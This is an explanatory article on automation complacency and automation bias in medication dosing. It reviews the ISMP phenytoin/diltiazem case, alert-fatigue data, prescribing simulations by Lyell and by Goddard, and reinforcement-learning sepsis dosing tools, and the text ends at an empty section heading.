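# Automation complacency in AI-assisted medicine and missed dosing errors

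## What automation complacency is and why it arises

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less often or less carefully because the user believes it to be reliable. Most research on it comes from aviation and process control, but it has become a concern in medicine as hospitals automate more of their work on drugs and doses. Usually, software proposes a dose or passes one on, and a doctor, pharmacist or nurse is responsible for stopping it if it is wrong. Sometimes the software puts forward a wrong dose and the patient receives it even though the clinician had every chance to catch it.

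AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on the quality of health care, describes the clinician who works with AI as the "final filter" for the machine's output. The agency adds that this arrangement relies on people to review the output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. A clinician may catch a wrong dose, and one that gets past the clinician may still do no injury, because the patient tolerates it or because someone notices before the second dose. How often the AI is wrong, how often clinicians miss the error, and how often patients are injured are therefore separate questions. Studies tend to measure only one of these, and readers then quote them as evidence about the others.

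### A wrong drug, and the terms for what happened

A case from Canada's national reporting system illustrates the terms. It appears in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* (2016), a newsletter article from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that works to prevent medication errors. An elderly patient came into hospital with new seizures. The admission orders included 300 mg of the anticonvulsant phenytoin every evening, handwritten under the brand name Dilantin. To enter the order, a member of the pharmacy staff typed "dil" and turned to a drop-down list of drugs. They were interrupted, and when they returned to the order they picked diltiazem 300 mg, a drug for high blood pressure and heart conditions.

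From then on, the screen of the ward's computer-controlled dispensing cabinet listed diltiazem. The nurse who went to the cabinet also had the patient's administration record, where a colleague had correctly handwritten Dilantin. The nurse noticed the discrepancy and followed the screen. The patient took one long-acting dose, and staff found the error the next morning, when the patient had markedly low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

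A person chose the wrong line in a list, and the machines carried that choice forward without miscalculating anything. ISMP points out that device users tend to forget that what looks fully automated may depend on something a person typed. A check on the size of the dose would not have caught the error, because 300 mg is an ordinary dose of either drug.

Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It overlaps with complacency, and many writers treat the two as one. But complacency concerns how often and how carefully someone monitors the machine, while bias concerns what the person does with its output. The nurse in the Canadian case looked carefully enough to see the conflict, and the bias affected how the nurse resolved it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a synthesis on which ISMP draws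 heavily, treats the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose a prescriber who relies on the ordering system to warn of excessive doses enters ten times the intended amount. The system has no upper limit for that drug, so no warning appears and the prescriber signs the order. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulation in which medical students missed the planted error in 77.8% of scenarios when the software failed to flag it, compared with 49.1% when they had no software.

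A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a machine, as the nurse did with the diltiazem. Lyell and colleagues also counted cases where a student withheld a safe medicine because of a false alert. ISMP classes the pharmacy staff member's choice from the list as automation bias too, but that seems doubtful. The list contained no recommendation, and picking the wrong line after an interruption looks more like an ordinary slip.

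### Alert fatigue, the opposite failure

Clinicians can also rely on software too little. Those with alert fatigue dismiss warnings without reading them because most earlier ones were unimportant. These dismissals appear in hospital records as overrides, which are clinicians' decisions to proceed against an alert or recommendation. An override can be correct, for instance when a patient needs a drug from the cabinet before a pharmacist has reviewed the order.

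A 2015 analysis in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory examined reports of medication errors that involved both health technology and an override. It started with 790 reports from two calendar years and excluded 207, including those in which the clinical situation had warranted the override. More than 75% of the remaining 583 reports described an error that reached the patient. This figure is a share of reported errors, not of all overrides, and an error can reach a patient without injuring them.

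Complacency and alert fatigue both develop through experience. Clinicians come to believe that warnings mean little after seeing many pointless ones, and that recommendations need no checking after many have been sound. The same prescriber can click past the alerts that appear and, within the hour, assume an order is safe because no alert appeared. A hospital that switches off its least useful alerts may therefore reduce fatigue but also give staff more occasions to trust the absence of an alert.

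### Where software acts between prescription and patient

A prescriber chooses the drug, dose, route and frequency and enters the order, which a pharmacist reviews. The pharmacy or a ward cabinet then dispenses the drug, and a nurse prepares it, gives it and watches the patient's response. Clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient, is used mostly in the early steps, while other machines are used in later ones.

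| Step | Software | Conventional or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | Order entry with alerts for allergies, interactions and excessive doses | Conventional: fixed rules and drug tables |
| Prescribing | Dose calculators that use weight, age or kidney function | Conventional: a set formula |
| Prescribing | Dose recommenders trained on the records of earlier patients | AI |
| Prescribing | Language models that answer treatment questions or draft plans | AI |
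| Pharmacy review | Interaction and dose-range checks | Conventional |
| Dispensing | Robots and ward cabinets | Conventional |
| Administration | Barcode scanning of the drug and the patient's wristband | Conventional |
| Administration | Infusion pumps with stored dose limits, and pumps that adjust their own rate | Mostly conventional; some self-adjusting pumps use learned models |

Each of these checks covers a narrow range of mistakes. An infusion pump may have a hard limit, a dose boundary the software will not let the user cross, but the limit does not account for the patient's diagnosis. Barcode scanning confirms that the drug in the nurse's hand matches the order. Relias Media's *Automation can reduce errors, but don’t jump before looking, ISMP says* notes that if someone prescribed the wrong drug or entered it wrongly in the pharmacy computer, the scan only helps bring the wrong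 drug to the correct patient. Several machines in a row can pass the same mistake. In 2013, a teenager in a US hospital received an antibiotic overdose that a robot had packed and a barcode scan had confirmed.

Software can also lead to drug errors without ever mentioning a dose. *Black Box Warning* (2023), a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultation, recounts a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and blood thinners. *Black Box Warning* anticipates similar commission errors with language models, such as starting HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

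Strictly, an AI-driven dosing error is a wrong dose that originates in the output of a learned model. The Canadian case does not meet this definition, and neither do most of the dosing errors involving software that hospitals have documented. Much of the evidence on complacency concerns alerts, cabinets and cockpit instruments that follow fixed rules. It applies to AI to the extent that complacency depends on the user's situation, in which a person busy with other work is watching a machine that is usually right.

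Learned models fail differently from simpler tools such as dose calculators, mostly in ways that make the clinician's task harder. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) warns that a model may still make a confident prediction for a patient unlike those in its training data, and that a busy clinician may not question it. A clinician can check a dose calculator's formula by hand, but Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that clinicians may be unable to assess all the factors behind a complex model's recommendation in a reasonable time. They call the result "decision substitution", because the clinician signs off on a decision that the model alone has made.

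### Attention, and the experiment of 1993

The leading explanation of complacency is that people have limited attention and direct it to the work that visibly needs it. A nurse with six patients does some tasks by hand and shares others with a machine. The manual tasks stop if the nurse neglects them, but the automated ones continue, usually correctly, so the nurse's attention shifts to the manual work. When nothing bad follows, the nurse has one more reason to watch the machine less closely next time. Saadeh and colleagues describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" in this sense, and add that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs.

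Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the founding experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main condition, they did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some subjects, reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

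After about 20 minutes, subjects whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than subjects whose routine had changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, subjects detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So they were able to see the failures, but missed more of them when they had other tasks to do and no reason to change their opinion of the routine.

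In this experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant with changing reliability, and the constant group included people whose automation was constantly poor. The sameness at least partly dulled their monitoring, though writers often reduce the experiment to the lesson that highly reliable machines breed complacency. When a routine swings between high and low reliability, its users keep seeing that it can fail. Hospital software seldom varies this way, because the people who maintain it try to keep its performance steady.

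ISMP's article also gives a misleading impression of this research. It cites Parasuraman's work for the claim that half of all users failed to detect any of the technology failures introduced over a typical working day, and gives the example of an important alert that did not fire. The 1993 subjects flew a simulated aircraft in half-hour sessions, so the share of them who missed every failure cannot be used as an estimate for nurses or pharmacists on a shift.

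### Reliability, rarity and workload

There is still good reason to expect people to check a machine less as it improves, because checking takes effort and each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile. ISMP adds that people often credit technology with more analytic power than it has, and that they become less likely to question it once they perceive it as about 70% reliable. If that is right, people become less suspicious at a level of reliability well below what any hospital would accept for a dosing tool.

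A later laboratory study, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), does not fit easily with a steady decline beyond that point. Its 96 participants watched several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They detected failures mostly equally well at all three levels, and eye tracking showed that they spread their attention about equally. Perhaps people had already relaxed at 70% reliability and relaxed little more above it, or perhaps someone who watches three displays side by side forms a single opinion of the whole set. Either way, the study does not support the idea that people must watch a tool less closely when it is right 95% of the time than when it is right 85% of the time.

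The participants overlooked the automation's misses, cases where it should have flagged something and did not, about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm gives the user something on the screen to examine, whereas after a miss the user has to find the problem unprompted. A prescriber is in this position when the ordering system has no limit for the drug being ordered. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* similarly warns that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

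Rare errors are harder to detect, however much or little a clinician trusts the system. If one dose in 5,000 is wrong when it reaches the bedside, a nurse who gives 50 doses a shift will meet a wrong dose about once every 100 shifts, without warning and with little practice in recognising one. AHRQ describes how vigilance can then decline over time. It also raises the possibility of deskilling, which means losing the ability to do a task unaided after long use of an aid. A deskilled clinician might check a dose and still not recognise an error that a complacent one could find by checking.

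A heavier workload leaves less attention for monitoring. In the 1993 experiment, participants monitored poorly when they had other tasks but efficiently when they did not, and in the 2019 study detection was worse in the high-workload condition. Lyell and Coiera's (2017) review of 40 studies, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in single tasks too, although researchers had long held that it arises only when people do several tasks at once. The single-task bias typically appeared in diagnosis rather than monitoring, and where the machine's answer was complicated to verify. This pattern is suggestive, because only six of the studies came from health care and few of the 40 tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

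If this account holds up, it explains a good deal about dosing. Glancing at a gauge takes almost no effort, and someone with nothing else to do will keep doing it. Working out whether a recommended dose suits an 80-year-old with failing kidneys and nine other prescriptions takes real effort, and a clinician with a free half-hour may still prefer to accept the recommendation. The simulation by Lyell and colleagues complicates this account, since neither interruptions nor longer, more complex scenarios changed the amount of bias they measured. However, their participants were students working through one scenario at a time, in conditions very different from a night shift.

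People can also look at information without taking it in. Lyell and colleagues mention earlier human-factors studies in which people made commission errors even though they had looked at all the information they needed, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing". This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's account, which concerns what people take in as well as where they look. It also fits their claim that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Some designers have therefore turned to cognitive forcing, a design that makes the user think first, for example by having a doctor record a decision before the AI's advice appears.

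### Why a second checker may add little

Hospitals often try to reduce the risk of missing an error by having another person check. If each of two nurses misses one wrong dose in ten, and their misses are independent, the pair will miss one in a hundred.

The calculation depends on the misses being unrelated. If the cabinet's screen lists the wrong drug and both nurses compare the packet with the screen, both will find a match, and the pair will miss as many wrong screens as one nurse alone. A second check is independent only if it uses a source that the first checker did not rely on, such as the prescriber's original order or a fresh calculation from the patient's weight. In the Canadian case, the nurse had such a source in hand, a handwritten entry that a colleague had verified against the order and signed, but the nurse relied on the screen instead.

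Another cause of complacency, according to ISMP, is that users reduce their effort or shed responsibility when an automated system performs the same function. The same may happen between colleagues. The prescriber signs the order knowing that the pharmacist and nurse will look at it later, the pharmacist assumes that the ordering system has checked the dose, and the nurse assumes that the pharmacist has. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects decisions in teams as well as in individuals, so adding people does not by itself prevent it.

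### The case for checking less

A serious objection is that checking a reliable aid less often may simply be sensible. In *Automation bias* (2011), a review of the errors that decision support introduces, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt say that most research shows it improves overall performance. A clinician who re-derived every dose would have less time for other work, and some patients would be worse off as a result.

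The trade-off can be written down. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's output is wrong, *d* the probability that a check catches a wrong output, *L* the harm that an uncaught error does, and *c* the cost of the check in time and attention that other work needs. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

When *p*, the chance that the software is wrong, falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the potential harm has to be ten times greater for the same check to be worthwhile. A person who follows this rule will check reliable software less than unreliable software and will occasionally miss an error. A missed error therefore does not prove complacency without evidence that the person checked less than the rule required.

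*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) proposes such a standard for the kind of flight simulation that complacency researchers use. Its model describes how an ideal operator would divide attention among the tasks and assigns a penalty to departures from that ideal. The best strategy in the model is the same however reliable the automation is. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties for their monitoring, which resembles complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make it worse as trust builds. Detection in such experiments is indeed poor, but the cause remains in dispute.

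A few observations in a hospital would help to distinguish complacency from saving effort sensibly. A clinician who saves effort sensibly should still check carefully where *L* is large, as with insulin or chemotherapy, and skim where little can go wrong. If checking declines equally for both, the rule does not explain the decline. The clinician's estimate of *p* should also be roughly right, and should change after a software update, for example, or with a type of patient the tool is rarely used for. ISMP similarly asks that users' trust closely match the technology's reliability.

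"Looking but not seeing" is even harder to defend as a way of saving effort, because the person has already made the effort to look and gains nothing from it. The same is true of the nurse at the cabinet, who had found the discrepancy and only needed to go back to the order to resolve it. Two sources disagreed about which drug a patient with seizures should get, and one of them had to be wrong, so the chance that the screen was wrong was now much higher than one in several thousand.

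The objection is still a valid criticism of how hospitals count their safeguards. A nurse who follows the rule may skip a check that the hospital assumes in its safety case will happen every time, because the nurse's *c* includes the needs of five other patients, while hospitals usually set *c* to zero.

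## Experiments on prescribing with correct and incorrect computer alerts

An alert system helps a prescriber when it flags a real error, but it can do harm when it misses one or warns about a safe drug. Lyell and colleagues built their prescribing simulation to measure these effects separately. The 120 participants were students in the final two years of medical degrees at Australian universities and would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. Their average age was 24, and only seven reported any training in electronic prescribing.

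Each student prescribed for nine invented patients in separate scenarios. Each scenario gave a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Three scenarios had no alerts. In another three, an alert appeared only for the dangerous medicine. In the last three, a false alert appeared for a safe medicine and none for the dangerous one. The researchers randomised which patient appeared under which condition, and every student prescribed under all three conditions, so neither harder patients nor weaker students can explain the differences between the conditions.

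The researchers also warned the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong. They told them to always check the alerts against a drug reference built into the system, and to believe the reference if the two disagreed. In fact the alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios that had them, which an attentive student could have discovered within a few patients.

### Missed errors and withheld medicines

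| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios counted | 324 | 338 | 356 |
| Genuine error missed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe medicine withheld | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts reduced missed errors by about 41 percentage points, more than the roughly 29 points that incorrect alerts added. Lyell and colleagues report the increase as "28.7% more" errors, which is a difference in percentage points. The students missed 58% more errors with incorrect alerts than with no alerts.

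They also report that incorrect alerts increased prescribing errors of all kinds by 86.6%, from 320 to 597. Most of that increase came from withheld medicines, so the 86.6% is not a rise in dangerous prescriptions. Students withheld 205 more safe drugs than they did without alerts and missed 118 more genuine errors, while their own mistakes, mainly in transcription, fell by 46.

The alert box may have contributed to the withheld medicines. Students had to either remove the medicine or override the alert and give a reason, so obeying a false alert took less effort than rejecting it. Those who overrode false alerts often cited the drug reference, correctly, as showing no problem. Some students also overrode correct alerts, and one reason they gave was "patient usual dose". This reason is risky on admission to hospital because the patient's kidney function or other medicines may have changed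 since that dose was set.

The interruptions had no significant effect on the students' errors. They were small dosing tasks that required the student to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose. When the student returned, the half-finished order was still on the screen, which may have made it easy to resume. Scenario length made a significant difference in only one comparison. Without alerts, students withheld a safe drug in 12.5% of the long scenarios and 3.3% of the short ones, but they missed nearly half of the genuine errors in both. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the long and short scenarios were too similar in difficulty to reveal an effect, so the result is only weak evidence that workload is harmless.

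### Wrong doses

Lyell and colleagues also sorted the missed errors by type, which separates wrong doses from other dangerous prescriptions.

| Missed errors | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 57 | 7 | 116 |
| Wrong dose | 55 | 9 | 72 |
| Interaction between drugs | 28 | 7 | 60 |
| Duplicated therapy | 19 | 5 | 29 |
| Total | 159 | 28 | 277 |

These counts of misses don't include the number of opportunities for each type of error, so they don't give a miss rate for doses. They can still be roughly compared across conditions, because random allocation should have spread the wrong-dose scenarios about evenly. Correct alerts prevented most of the missed wrong doses. Incorrect alerts increased missed wrong doses by 31%, or by about a fifth after adjusting for the larger number of scenarios in that condition. In the same condition, missed wrong drugs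 doubled and missed interactions more than doubled.

Incorrect alerts thus affected wrong doses less than other types of error. This may be because students were already poor at spotting bad doses without alerts, so incorrect alerts could do less harm. The counts are too small and come from too few scenarios to support a firm conclusion.

The students also introduced wrong doses of their own, which the alerts were not set up to catch. They made 43 of these errors without alerts, 29 with correct alerts and 22 with incorrect alerts. Adding them to the missed doses gives 98 wrong doses without alerts, 38 with correct alerts and 94 with incorrect alerts. By this count, incorrect alerts did not increase the number of wrong doses prescribed, although students detected fewer of the planted ones. Nothing in the design explains why the students' own dosing errors fell, and the fall may have been due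 to chance.

### What students looked up

The simulated system logged each visit to the drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), by the same research group, analysed this log but left out the interrupted scenarios. The data came from the same 120 students, so the analysis helps to explain the original finding but does not replicate it.

Students opened the reference entry for the dangerous medicine in 47% of scenarios without alerts, 44% of those with correct alerts, and 15% of those with incorrect alerts. The false alert may have diverted them, since they opened the entry for the medicine it named in about half of the scenarios where it appeared. With incorrect alerts, 46% of those who opened the dangerous medicine's entry still prescribed the medicine, compared with 83% of those who did not open it.

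In these uninterrupted scenarios, students missed 77% of the errors with incorrect alerts and 47% without alerts. By a rough calculation, fewer look-ups would account for about 12 of those 30 percentage points. If the students with incorrect alerts had opened the entry as often as they did without alerts, and had still missed 46% of errors when they opened it and 83% when they didn't, they would have missed about 65% overall.

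Much of the remaining difference comes from students who never opened the entry. Without alerts, 42.5% of them still caught the error, presumably from what they already knew, compared with only 17.2% with incorrect alerts. The students had the same knowledge in both conditions but seem to have used less of it when an alert system was running. This split cannot be exact, because students who look up a drug unprompted probably already suspect a problem with it.

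Students also spent a smaller share of their time on the reference when they had alerts. In scenarios where they opened it, the share was 34% without alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Students who missed errors spent only slightly less of their time on it than those who caught them (24.7% against 28.4%), a difference of about six seconds in a short scenario of typical length.

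*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* also cites an analysis of the students' mental workload, which found that students who missed errors were under significantly lower cognitive load than those who caught them. The researchers had expected overload to explain the missed errors. The students who missed errors may instead have put less effort into the task because a machine seemed to be doing part of it.

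### How reliable alerts have to be

The three miss rates allow an estimate of when an imperfect alert system is better than none. Let *s* be the share of genuine errors that the system flags. Students missed 8.3% of flagged errors and 77.8% of unflagged ones, so the percentage missed overall is

8.3*s* + 77.8(1 − *s*).

Without alerts the figure was 49.1%. The system leaves fewer missed errors once *s* exceeds 28.7/69.5, or about 41%.

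| Share of errors flagged | Share of all errors missed | Share of missed errors that were unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 90% |
| 70% | 29% | 80% |
| 90% | 15% | 51% |
| 99% | 9% | 9% |

Out of 1,000 genuine errors, a system that flags 90% would leave about 153 missed, compared with 491 without it. About half of the 153 would be among the 100 errors that the system failed to flag. A hospital that investigated its missed errors would therefore find that the system had given no alert in about half of these cases, even though it had prevented more than 300 others. Case histories collected after the event can therefore make useful software look dangerous.

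The calculation assumes that people check just as carefully when the system is right 99% of the time as when it is right half of the time. Lyell and colleagues doubt this, and expect clinicians to become even worse at catching failures as software improves. Even if prescribers missed every unflagged error, though, the break-even point would rise only to about 56%. A system that flagged 90% of errors would leave 17% missed instead of 15%, a small increase because so few errors would go unflagged.

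The result depends far more on how often people override correct alerts, which the students rarely did. If prescribers overrode 46% of correct alerts, a system that flagged 90% of errors would be no better than having no system. Overrides are common in practice, so alert fatigue could cancel the benefit more easily than complacency could.

Other assumptions are harder to test. The 77.8% figure comes from scenarios that also contained a false alert, which may have drawn students away from the dangerous drug or made them more suspicious of the software. No condition tested a missing alert on its own. The formula also treats all errors as alike, whereas a real system tends to flag errors that someone thought to write a rule for. If prescribers would have caught many of those unaided, the system helps less than the formula implies.

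Unflagged errors might also differ from flagged ones in severity. With *s* at 90%, they would have to be about 13 times as harmful on average for the system to do more harm than good through missed errors. That is unlikely across a whole formulary, but it could happen if the software had no upper dose limit for a few very dangerous drugs.

False alerts also led prescribers to withhold safe medicines. Without alerts, prescribers withheld them 7.4% of the time. Correct alerts reduced this to 5.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant, but false alerts raised it to 64.3%. On these numbers, a system that gave false alerts in more than about 4% of scenarios would cause prescribers to withhold more safe medicines than they would with no alerts.

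### General practitioners who prescribed before and after advice

For her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) had 26 general practitioners in Britain's National Health Service each prescribe for 20 invented patients. The simulator displayed its advice only after the doctor had prescribed for a patient, so the study recorded what each doctor would have done without the software. The doctor could then change the answer. The advice was right for 70% of the cases and wrong for the rest.

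The doctors prescribed correctly in 50.4% of the 520 cases before seeing the advice and in 58.3% afterwards. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. Fifteen of the 26 doctors changed at least one right prescription to a wrong one. Goddard counted an answer as wrong if it had the wrong drug, an incorrect dose or a contraindication, but did not report a separate result for doses. If a doctor named the right drug without a dose and then adopted a wrong dose from the advice, she recorded a right answer turned wrong.

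The 27 harmful changes amount to 17.3% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. This figure understates how easily the doctors were misled, because a doctor whose first answer is already wrong cannot be led from right to wrong. If the doctors were right beforehand in about half of these cases, as they were overall, they dropped about a third of their right answers after wrong advice. By the same reasoning, they corrected a little over a third of their wrong answers after right advice, so they followed good and bad advice at nearly the same rate. Goddard's own test is consistent with this. Among the changes that altered whether an answer was right, 28.4% were harmful, no different from what chance would produce with advice that was wrong 30% of the time.

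Suppose a doctor cannot tell good advice from bad, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the software's. Let *a* be the share of the doctor's first answers that are right, *r* the share of the advice that is right, and *q* the rate at which the doctor adopts advice that conflicts with the first answer. The advice then corrects a share *q* × *r* × (1 − *a*) of prescriptions and spoils a share *q* × *a* × (1 − *r*). It does more good than harm when *r* is greater than *a*, whatever the value of *q*.

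Goddard's doctors were right half of the time and their software was right 70% of the time, so using it made them more accurate. A specialist who was right 90% of the time would become less accurate by using the same software in the same way. The specialist could still benefit by adopting good advice more often than bad, but Goddard found little sign that her doctors did this.

Experience did not give them that ability. Doctors with more years in practice changed their answers less often, but their first answers were no more accurate. Distrust did not reliably protect doctors either. Four said they found the simulator unreliable, but all four changed some answers on its advice, and two of them made harmful changes.

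Goddard also hoped to test time pressure, but too few doctors took part. A mailing to 3,005 doctors produced 23 visits to the study website, and the volunteers may have been unusually interested in such software. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice. Goddard prevented the doctors from rereading the case, which limits the effect of second thoughts but does not remove it. Some of the harmful changes may have come from doctors who were unsure of their first answer.

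### Two figures from Goddard's review

The thesis also details the evidence from the systematic review by Goddard and colleagues. The review covered 74 papers, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, a paper on the legal control of automated decisions. Two of the review's results, 26% and 6–11%, are easy to confuse because both concern people misled by software.

The 26% comes from pooling four controlled studies in health care, in which some participants made decisions with faulty computer output and others made them without it. Participants with faulty output erred in 231 of 427 decisions (about 54%), and those without it erred in 172 of 407 (about 42%). Faulty output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%), which does not mean that people followed 26% of the bad advice.

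Three of the four studies concerned electrocardiograms. In the fourth, nurses tried to detect errors in drug infusions for children, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders. They erred in 38 of 72 decisions with the computer-generated orders and 29 of 72 with the handwritten ones, a difference that could easily be chance. It is also doubtful that the extra errors came from automation bias, since a printed order gives the nurse no advice. The pooled figure therefore depends mainly on the electrocardiogram studies and provides little evidence about dosing.

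The 6–11% range comes from four other studies, in which clinicians answered questions before and after consulting a system. It is the share of all cases in which they changed a right answer to a wrong one, which Goddard calls a negative consultation. The comparable figure from her own study is 5.2%. The other studies also found benefits. In one, clinicians gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. In another, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians changed right answers to wrong ones in 7% of cases.

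A range like this depends on how often the system was wrong, which the studies did not report, so it cannot be used as a general rate of automation bias. If the advice in Goddard's experiment had been wrong in 3% of cases instead of 30%, her 5.2% might have fallen to about 0.5% even if the doctors had treated the advice just as carefully.

### Language models as medication checkers

A language model that reviews a drug chart can flag an error, miss it or wrongly flag a safe order, so the same measurements apply to it. After a miss, a conventional alert system displays nothing, while a language model may write that the order is appropriate and explain why. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that such fluent and assured language could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

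If the concern is right, clinicians will miss more than 77.8% of the errors that a language model overlooks. Even if they missed all of them, however, the share of all errors missed would rise by about two percentage points for a checker that finds 90% of errors, according to the earlier calculation. A persuasive model could do more harm by confidently objecting to safe drugs or doses, because that harm grows with the number of objections and does not shrink as the model finds more real errors.

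*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, a randomised trial of helpful and unhelpful AI, discusses algorithmic aversion, the opposite of complacency. It describes earlier research in which people lost trust in a forecasting system after seeing it make a mistake, even though the system outperformed human forecasters. A pharmacist who catches a language model inventing a dose limit might likewise dismiss its next correct warning. If this happened often, it would do more harm than complacency, as with conventional alerts.

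A model's score on a set of planted errors gives only *s*, the share it flags. Goddard made the same criticism of research on earlier decision support, most of which measured the systems' accuracy without having clinicians use them. To estimate benefit and harm, an experiment would have to measure how many errors pharmacists or prescribers miss without the model, with it when it is right, and with it when it is wrong, as well as how many safe orders they change because of it. Lyell and colleagues' design would work for this with few changes.

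### From simulated prescriptions to patients

The student experiment is good evidence that the quality of alerts affects what people prescribe, because the same students prescribed with and without alerts, in random combinations. Its percentages are much less likely to hold on a ward. Experienced prescribers know more about the drugs and should miss fewer errors unaided. A real patient gives them more reason to check, but they also have less time, and they have used the same software for years rather than about an hour. Lyell and colleagues accept that the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

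The experiment also did not measure injury. The pharmacist rated how severe the harm could have been if a patient had taken the medicine. In a hospital, another pharmacist and a nurse would still have had a chance to stop the medicine from reaching the patient.

The largest difference from real prescribing may be how common errors are. Every simulated patient had a dangerous medicine on the list, so one order in three was dangerous in the short scenarios and one in eight in the long ones. Goddard cites a one-month study of 36,200 prescriptions in which 1.5% contained a prescribing error, about a quarter of them serious. At that rate, 1,000 prescriptions would include 15 errors. If prescribers behaved like the students, a system that flagged 90% of those errors would prevent about five that would otherwise get through. If it also raised false alerts on 3% of the safe prescriptions, it would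 lead prescribers to withhold about 17 more safe medicines.

Prescribers would be unlikely to keep behaving like the students under those conditions. They would see about 30 false alerts for every 13 or 14 correct ones, and would start to override alerts after repeatedly finding them wrong. Fewer patients would then go without a medicine they needed, but prescribers would probably also override more of the correct alerts, which provide nearly all of the system's benefit.

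## Experiments in which intensive care doctors receive unsafe AI doses

The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment could open a drug reference to check whether an alert was right. Intensive care doctors have no such reference for the doses they adjust from hour to hour in sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can lower blood pressure until the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluid and, if fluid is not enough, with a vasopressor, a drug such as noradrenaline that narrows the blood vessels.

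Too little fluid or vasopressor can lead to organ failure and death. But excess fluid builds up in the body and is also a risk factor for organ failure, and excess vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), a paper on accountability and safety, describes the traditional approach, in which doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, usually give at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and then add a vasopressor if the patient is still in shock. According to the paper, no single pressure target suits every patient, and the right balance of fluid and vasopressor is still disputed. Experimenters can therefore call a particular dose dangerous but can seldom say which dose is correct.

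### The AI Clinician

Most of these experiments grew out of the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the best long-term result. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients in Boston intensive care units, divided into four-hour blocks. The software sorted each block into one of 750 patient states according to vital signs, laboratory results and similar data. In each state it could choose among 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor.

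The software received a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and a penalty if not. It used the sequences of states, doses and outcomes to estimate the future reward to expect after each action in each state, called a Q-value. It then recommended the action with the highest Q-value. It can therefore recommend a treatment that few doctors would choose, if the few patients who received it did well.

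In a separate set of patients, Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest when the doses doctors gave matched the software's. This is limited evidence for the software's doses, because doctors may agree with it most often about patients who are easier to treat. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) note in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that critics have objected that the recommendations often depart from bedside doctors' best understanding, possibly because of biases in how the evaluation weights patients' outcomes.

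The developers then ran the software in "shadow mode", showing its advice on recent patients to off-duty doctors. Imperial College London has planned a study, *AI Clinician XP2*, that would use the software at the bedsides of real patients in four units, but the study was still registered as "not yet enrolling" in early 2026. The evidence on how doctors respond to the software's advice therefore comes from invented or past patients.

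### How far advice moves a prescription

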